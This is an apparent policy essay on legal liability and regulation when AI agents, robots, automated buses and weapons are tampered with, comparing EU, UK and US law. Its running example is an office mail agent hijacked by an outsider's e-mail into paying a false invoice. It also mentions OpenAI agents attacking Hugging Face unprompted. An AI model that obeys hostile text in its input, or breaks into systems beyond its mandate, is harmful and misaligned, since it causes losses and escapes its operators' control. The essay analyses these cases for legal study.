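Suppose an outsider e-mails the warehouse's mail agent and gets it to pay a false invoice. Paying invoices isn't one of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply. However, draft guidelines that Gardhouse and colleagues describe would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes the listed uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. The warehouse's protection under Article 15 could then depend on whether the vendor's documents suggest that the agent can also screen job applicants, which is a listed use.

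Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents. The deployer's duties support this, since even the deployer of a high-risk system has no separate duty to secure it against hijacking. The deployer has to follow the instructions, supervise the system, keep logs and report problems. A voluntary code of practice calls for extensive security measures from the developers of the most powerful models. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, a developer can't foresee every risk that arises once somebody connects its model to particular tools. For example, only the warehouse knows that its agent can pay €500 without asking anyone.

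One answer to this argument is that a provider can put security steps in its instructions, which deployers of high-risk systems must follow. Another is that general laws already cover part of the problem. If the hijacked agent leaks personal data, EU data-protection law requires the warehouse to have taken suitable precautions, and usually to report the breach within 72 hours. Larger companies in sectors such as transport and energy also have cybersecurity duties. These rules cover leaked data and essential services fairly well, but an ordinary company that merely loses money may have broken none of them.

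The Cyber Resilience Act could affect the agent's vendor more than the AI Act does, if the agent is software that the warehouse installs and not purely an online service. From December 2027, such products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. If being open to hijacking through text counts as such a vulnerability, nobody could lawfully sell an agent that reads e-mail, because no vendor can fully prevent such hijacking. Regulators are unlikely to interpret the Act so strictly, since it bases its requirements on a risk assessment. They could reasonably expect the vendor to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

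The office agent has the least protection when a vendor pushes an update the customer doesn't want. If the vendor changes a hosted model that isn't high-risk, no rule in the table requires it to warn a business customer, and the warehouse can rely only on its contract. EU consumers have more protection, because a separate law lets them end a contract for a digital service if a change harms their use of it more than slightly.

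An operator's duties after retraining a model depend on what the retrained model is for. The warehouse could fine-tune its mail agent on old invoices without becoming a provider, even if this weakened the model's safeguards. If it retrained the agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Retraining the robot could make the warehouse a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation if the change created a new danger that required extra protection.

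| Intervention | Office agent (EU) | Warehouse robot (EU) | Road vehicle (EU) | Autonomous weapon (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacks it | **None** under the AI Act unless the agent is high-risk; data-protection duties if personal data leaks | Vendor must report a flaw that attackers have exploited | Manufacturer must detect attacks, respond and report | Designers must build in anti-tamper measures; testers must try to interfere |
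| The vendor pushes an unwanted update | **None** for a business using a hosted model that isn't high-risk | From December 2027, security fixes separate from new features where feasible | Notice before installation, but **no right to refuse** | Tests after each change; contracts must bar vendors from degrading critical systems |
| The operator retrains the model | **None** unless the new use is high-risk | From January 2027, a manufacturer's duties if the change is substantial | **None** for the operator under Regulations 155 and 156 | New senior approval if the algorithms differ substantially |

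### What regulators have enforced

The AI Act's high-risk rules and the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties don't apply yet, so nobody can have broken them. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied only since September 2026, and no regulator appears to have announced a fine for missing them. Regulators also don't appear to have announced any fines under the American rule on Chinese and Russian car technology, which affects only cars from model year 2027 onwards.

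Regulation 155 has changed what companies sell, even though it hasn't led to any well-known fine. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics didn't meet the regulation and the company decided not to redesign them. The approval requirement is easy to enforce, since a carmaker can't register new cars without approval. It is much harder for an authority to check whether manufacturers still monitor for attacks ten years after the sale.

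The clearest penalties against an autonomous vehicle company were for giving a false account of an accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging. The company later paid the regulator $1.5 million, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report.

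Neither sum was large for a company that General Motors had spent billions on. California did far more damage when it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, which took the driverless cars off the state's roads at once. Nobody had tampered with the taxi, but the case suggests how reporting rules might work after tampering. The regulator depended on the company's account of what the car had done, and the strongest sanction was stopping the service.

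There is much less public evidence about weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. Some secrecy is reasonable, because enemies could use a list of those weapons to prepare for them. But the department could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers without naming any weapons.

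In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it entered service. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

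The auditors were checking projects against a 2021 memo, not Directive 3000.09, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive. It does raise doubts about who would notice an altered weapon, because the directive also relies on monitoring after a system enters service. The office that helps teach staff about the principles was allowed to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

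## Who is liable when a tampered system does harm?

A regulator's fine goes to the government, so people hurt by a tampered system have to claim compensation separately. The intruder is the obvious person to claim from, but may be abroad, unidentified or unable to pay. In that case, the victims have to turn to a vendor, an operator or an insurer, each of whom can usually blame someone else.

### What crime has the intruder committed?

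Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, an attacker who creates a significant risk of death or serious injury can go to prison for life. The Act probably also covers hijacking an agent by e-mail, even though the agent's owner wants it to receive mail from strangers. The High Court held in 2006 that a company's consent to receive e-mail didn't extend to messages meant to disrupt its systems, in a case where a teenager had sent about five million e-mails to a former employer.

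A smaller British offence now covers self-driving software too. It was already illegal to tamper with the brakes or other "mechanism" of a vehicle on a road without lawful authority or reasonable cause. Section 55 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extended "mechanism" to equipment that allows control of a vehicle by something other than a person inside it, and to that equipment's software and data. The maximum penalty is a £1,000 fine, so prosecutors would choose a more serious offence for an attack that hurt anyone. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, which adds that the law on vehicle parts now covers software as well. An authorised mechanic could break that law, because it bans fitting unsuitable parts even if the owner agreed.

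People with legitimate access are harder to prosecute. A police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a police database, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the main federal hacking law. He was allowed to use the database, and his improper purpose made no difference. On that reading, an engineer who copies model weights she is allowed to open at work hasn't broken the hacking law by doing so, though she may have stolen a trade secret. Damaging a system is a separate offence under the same law. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an administrator who had deleted his employer's files, although his job gave him full access to the computers.

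A vendor's liability depends a lot on the contract. In 1993 a British magistrates' court convicted a programmer who had triggered a hidden lock in a customer's software during a dispute over payment. He owned the copyright, but the contract hadn't given him the right to disable the program. A vendor whose contract does reserve that right would probably have a defence.

Prosecutors must also prove that a person had the necessary intent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently nobody had told them to. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, which discusses that incident, explains that an AI system has no legal personality in English law and so can't be liable. A prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at the company intended the break-in, whereas a civil claim may need only carelessness.

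### Suing for carelessness or for a defect

*Negligence* is carelessness that causes harm to someone the defendant had a duty to protect. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that a claimant in England must also show the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. An operator that ignored a critical patch for six months looks careless. A vendor that met every security rule may have taken reasonable care even if it shipped a flaw.

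Under *strict product liability*, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. This is easier than proving negligence, but a successful attack doesn't prove a defect. Channon and Marson (2021), in *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a cheap car isn't defective merely because it lacks an expensive car's safety features, and that the same may be true of security features. The claimant may also need to hire expensive experts to find the flaw.

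The vendor's natural defence is that the intruder broke the *chain of causation*, so the crime, not the flaw, caused the harm. Courts often accept this when nobody could have expected the crime. The defence is weak when the flaw is in security, because the missing protection was supposed to keep criminals out. For this reason, American courts commonly hold a defendant responsible for a crime it carelessly failed to guard against. English courts are more reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong, but they make exceptions, for example when the defendant had taken responsibility for protecting the victim.

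An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit as part of their work, but not always when the employee acted out of spite. In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues because he had a grudge against the company. He was sentenced to eight years in prison, and in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons didn't have to compensate the employees for what he did. Someone hurt by a robot after a vendor's engineer altered it out of revenge might face the same obstacle, and would then need to show that the vendor was careless in its own controls or that the robot was defective.

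### The missing share

Suppose an intruder takes over an automated bus through an unpatched flaw, causes €3 million in injuries by crashing it, and is never found. A court assigns 60% of the fault to the intruder, 30% to the vendor for being slow to fix the flaw, and 10% to the operator for keeping the bus running despite knowing about the flaw.

Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. The passengers can collect €900,000 from the vendor and €300,000 from the operator, but not the other €1.8 million. Under *joint and several liability*, they can collect the full €3 million from either company, which can then ask the other to contribute. If the companies divide the €3 million in proportion to their fault, the vendor pays €2.25 million and the operator €750,000.

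If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the operator has to pay all €3 million even though it was only 10% at fault. That is harsh, and it is the main argument against joint liability. But somebody has to bear the intruder's share, and the passengers could do even less than the operator to prevent the attack.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, the passengers may be able to claim full compensation from the vendor without any division of fault. The new rules, in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (Older summaries give 9 December because they predate a May 2026 correction.) The previous directive, from 1985, still covers anything sold earlier, which will include most buses on the road for years.

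Each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026 (Article 22). Germany's government proposed its version in 2025. An injured person generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so passengers in a country that missed the deadline could have a weaker claim.

Article 4(1) of the directive defines software as a product. The recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, add that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet, so a model on the vendor's servers can be a defective product. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplied it commercially, but a company that builds it into a bus can be liable for its flaws.

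A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. The vendor of a connected bus therefore remains liable for the updates it sends and the security fixes it fails to send.

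Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of safety-related cybersecurity rules. If the claimant shows that the vendor broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes a defect under Article 10(2). The security duties in the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help injured people as well as regulators.

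Under Article 13(1), a third party's contribution to the harm, here the intruder's, doesn't reduce the vendor's liability. The text published by the Council of the European Union gives the example of "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability". If the bus was defective, the vendor owes the passengers €3 million and can then try to recover part of that from the operator under national law.

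The answer is less certain if the vendor had released a patch that the operator never installed. One recital excuses a manufacturer when the defect was the lack of an update that the manufacturer had supplied but the owner failed to install. But the passengers could argue that the defect was the original flaw, which was in the bus when the vendor sold it. Courts will have to settle this. The passengers' compensation can fall only if they, or someone they are responsible for, were at fault, so the operator's failure to install the patch would not reduce it.

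A stolen signing key raises a similar difficulty because the vendor could deny that an update it never approved was within its control. The passengers would probably do better to argue that a bus is unsafe if one stolen key is enough to reprogram it.

Operators can become liable too. Under Article 8(2), a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Article 4(18) leaves the meaning of "substantial" to product-safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the manufacturer must not have foreseen the change in its risk assessment, and the change must create a new danger, alter the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. An operator that retrained the bus's driving model on its own routes might meet this test. It could still avoid liability under Article 11(1)(g) by proving that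 the defect was in a part it hadn't changed.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to get evidence. Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9. If the defendant doesn't, Article 10(2) again presumes a defect. Under such a rule, Tesla's failure to produce the crash data in *Benavides* might have counted heavily against it. A recital extends the presumption to products that lack logging required by law. Article 10(4) also presumes a defect if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty and can show that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

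The directive has large gaps. It compensates only people, not companies, and it excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used exclusively for work. A warehouse whose hijacked mail agent paid a false invoice would get nothing. Claims normally expire ten years after the sale, and a city bus can run for longer than that. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but an ordinary security patch doesn't. Under Article 11(1)(e), a vendor can avoid liability for a flaw that nobody could have discovered with the best knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence.

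National traffic law may fill some of these gaps. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries without proof of fault. If someone uses the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead, unless the keeper's fault made that use possible. An operator that knowingly ran an unpatched bus would probably remain liable.

### Great Britain's insurers

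In Great Britain, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to compensate the people injured. They don't have to prove fault or a defect. Under section 5, the insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the injured people, such as the vendor.

Under Section 4, a policy can exclude an insured person's injuries if they result directly from software alterations that the policy prohibits and that the person made or knew about. It can also exclude them if they result from a failure to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was "safety-critical". The insurer still has to pay injured people who aren't insured under the policy, such as pedestrians, but it can reclaim the money from the insured person responsible, as far as the policy allows.

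The first exception doesn't cover an intruder's secret change, because the insured person neither made it nor knew about it. The second could create a problem for an operator that holds back updates to inspect them, as Ruter plans to do with its buses in Norway. If a British operator delayed a safety-critical fix for two weeks and someone exploited the flaw in that time, the operator might have to repay its insurer. Operators should therefore agree on an inspection period with the insurer in advance.

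The insurer's duty may not cover a hijacked vehicle. Under section 8, a vehicle is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. An intruder who steers the bus from a laptop is arguably controlling it, but one who plants faulty software and leaves may not be. It would make little sense for the passengers' compensation to depend on this difference. Channon and Marson note that ordinary motor insurance already protects victims of deliberate harm, and quote a 1964 judgment that the policy must cover any use by the motorist, "be it a murderous use or a playful use". In a consultation response, the actuaries' professional body IFoA (2021) agreed that insurers shouldn't be able to exclude hacking, and compared a hacked vehicle to a stolen one.

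The question is still theoretical. These sections of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and it doesn't appear to have listed any. They should cover vehicles authorised under the scheme planned for 2027.

For other machines, claimants have to use general law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how that law applies to AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that wasn't deliberate, so it doesn't deal with the intruder, but it does bear on careless vendors and operators. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects existing contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) to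 cope with most cases. It also reports that the taskforce, in its draft, expected courts to often treat an AI system as a tool of whoever controls it. The statement isn't binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, so a judge could disagree.

A British warehouse worker injured by a tampered system may get more help from a 1969 Act than from anything written about AI. The Act makes an employer liable if defective equipment injures an employee and the defect was a third party's fault, even if nobody can identify that third party. No court appears to have decided whether tampered software counts as a defect in equipment, but the Act is well suited to cases where the intruder is never found. British employers must also carry insurance for injuries to their staff.

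### Fifty sets of rules in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, notes that Florida allows claims for strict liability, negligence and breach of warranty, while Indiana doesn't allow claims for breach of an implied warranty. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. A claim against the vendor is generally weaker if the customer has substantially changed the product, so an operator that retrains a robot's model may give the vendor a defence.

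Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation and other people's fault. If someone hijacks an autonomous bus, for example, the vendor can still argue that the hijacker is to blame.

States also divide damages among defendants differently. In negligence cases, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Florida generally uses several liability, which is why Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation in *Benavides*. But Florida courts have traditionally refused to let a careless defendant shift blame onto a deliberate criminal, so the victims of a hijacked bus might recover more there than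 the victims of a distracted driver.

| Rule | What the passengers can collect | Who bears the intruder's €1.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €1.2 million | The passengers |
| Joint and several liability | €3 million | The vendor and operator |
| California negligence law, if €2 million of the loss is economic | €2.4 million | The vendor and operator bear €1.2 million, the passengers €600,000 |
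| EU directive, if the bus was defective | €3 million | The vendor, unless it recovers some from others |
| British insurer's duty, if the bus was "driving itself" | €3 million | The insurer, unless it recovers some from others |

No American court appears to have ruled in 2026 on who must pay for injuries caused by a hijacked autonomous machine. In the closest well-known case, which followed the Jeep demonstration of 2015, owners sued Fiat Chrysler, arguing that they had paid too much for insecure cars. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2022 because they hadn't produced evidence of any financial loss. So a vendor may owe its customers nothing for a dangerous flaw until someone exploits it.

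### Does liability deter tampering?

The threat of a lawsuit won't deter an intruder who doesn't expect to be caught. It may persuade vendors and operators to make intrusions harder, but only if they expect to pay for most of the harm.

Suppose the bus vendor could spend €500,000 a year on better security, which would cut the yearly chance of a €20 million attack from 4% to 1%. That prevents an average of €600,000 in harm a year, so the spending is worthwhile. A vendor that always had to pay in full would buy the upgrade. If it expected to pay only a 30% share, the upgrade would save it €180,000 a year, and a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. It also wouldn't buy it if half the victims couldn't prove their claims, since the saving would then be €300,000.

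Very large losses weaken the incentive further. Suppose a worse attack would cause €200 million in harm, and the upgrade would cut its annual chance from 0.4% to 0.1%. The average harm prevented is still €600,000 a year. But a vendor worth €30 million can't lose more than €30 million, so the upgrade saves it only €90,000 a year. Liability therefore gives vendors the weakest incentive to prevent attacks on a whole fleet, which are the attacks most worth preventing.

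Caps have the same effect where the law allows them. A cap in the vendor's contract limits what the operator can recover, but not what injured strangers can recover. Article 15 of the EU directive forbids limiting an injured person's claim by contract or national law. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million.

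Real companies can also lose customers and permits, as Cruise did in California, so their motives are stronger than these sums suggest. A company that sells office software to businesses has less to fear from regulators or injury claims.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a vendor's incentive to prevent tampering. A vendor may become careless if its insurer pays for crashes. But the insurer can charge more for a fleet with one shared password, or refuse to cover a vendor that takes months to release patches. To set premiums well, the insurer needs to know how often attacks succeed and which defences prevent them. Attacks on autonomous fleets have been too rare to provide that information.

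Insurers also exclude some of the worst cases. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion because its policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties later settled. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks. A state is the attacker most likely to stop a whole city's buses, so the vendor might have no cover for such an attack.

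### Proposals for strict liability and compulsory insurance

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. According to IAPP, operators couldn't have escaped liability by showing that they had taken care or that the AI had acted autonomously. The proposal capped compensation for injuries from a single incident at €2 million, which would have left the passengers €1 million short. The European Commission instead proposed a milder directive on proof and disclosure in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

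The American law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes a more ambitious way to handle losses too large to pay. Courts could award extra damages in smaller cases when the defendant had also risked a much larger disaster, and AI developers would have to carry insurance. In the bus example, a €3 million crash could bring a much larger award if the same flaw had exposed 10,000 vehicles. The vendor would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and two juries' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

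Vendors object that strict liability punishes companies that did everything reasonable and discourages useful products. Channon and Marson expect that innovation would be majorly disrupted if manufacturers had to compensate every victim of a mass attack. The objection is much stronger for a small maker of software components than for a large bus company, which can spread the cost over many fares. Article 12(2) of the EU directive provides limited relief by letting a small software company agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't recover from it the compensation paid to victims. Injured people can still claim in full.

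Liability that depends on control could also encourage bad designs. A vendor might give up its ability to send updates to avoid blame for not sending them, which would leave old flaws in place. In the EU, rules that require years of security fixes should prevent this. A vendor might also lock owners out of their machines to avoid liability for changes other people make, which would hurt independent repairers.

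Compulsory insurance protects victims if a vendor goes bankrupt, but one bad update could bankrupt the insurer. Car insurance works because accidents are spread over time, whereas an attack on 10,000 vehicles that caused €50,000 of harm each would cost €500 million at once. Channon and Marson write that insurers seem to oppose covering mass hacking even where they could recover the money from the manufacturer. The two propose a national guarantee fund to compensate victims. Britain already has a similar body, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which uses a levy on insurers to pay people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Article 8(5) of the EU directive allows such schemes for victims who can't recover from anyone, preferably without public money.

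A fund would pay the bus passengers even if the intruder vanished and the vendor went bankrupt. But if every vendor paid the same levy, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. The levy could be higher for vendors that use one key for a whole fleet or leave known flaws unpatched, which regulators can check without waiting for an attack. Such a fund, combined with compulsory insurance for ordinary accidents, seems best for vehicles and heavy robots, which can badly hurt people who never chose to use them. It is harder to justify for a mail agent, whose owner can limit how much the agent can spend and insure against the remaining risk.
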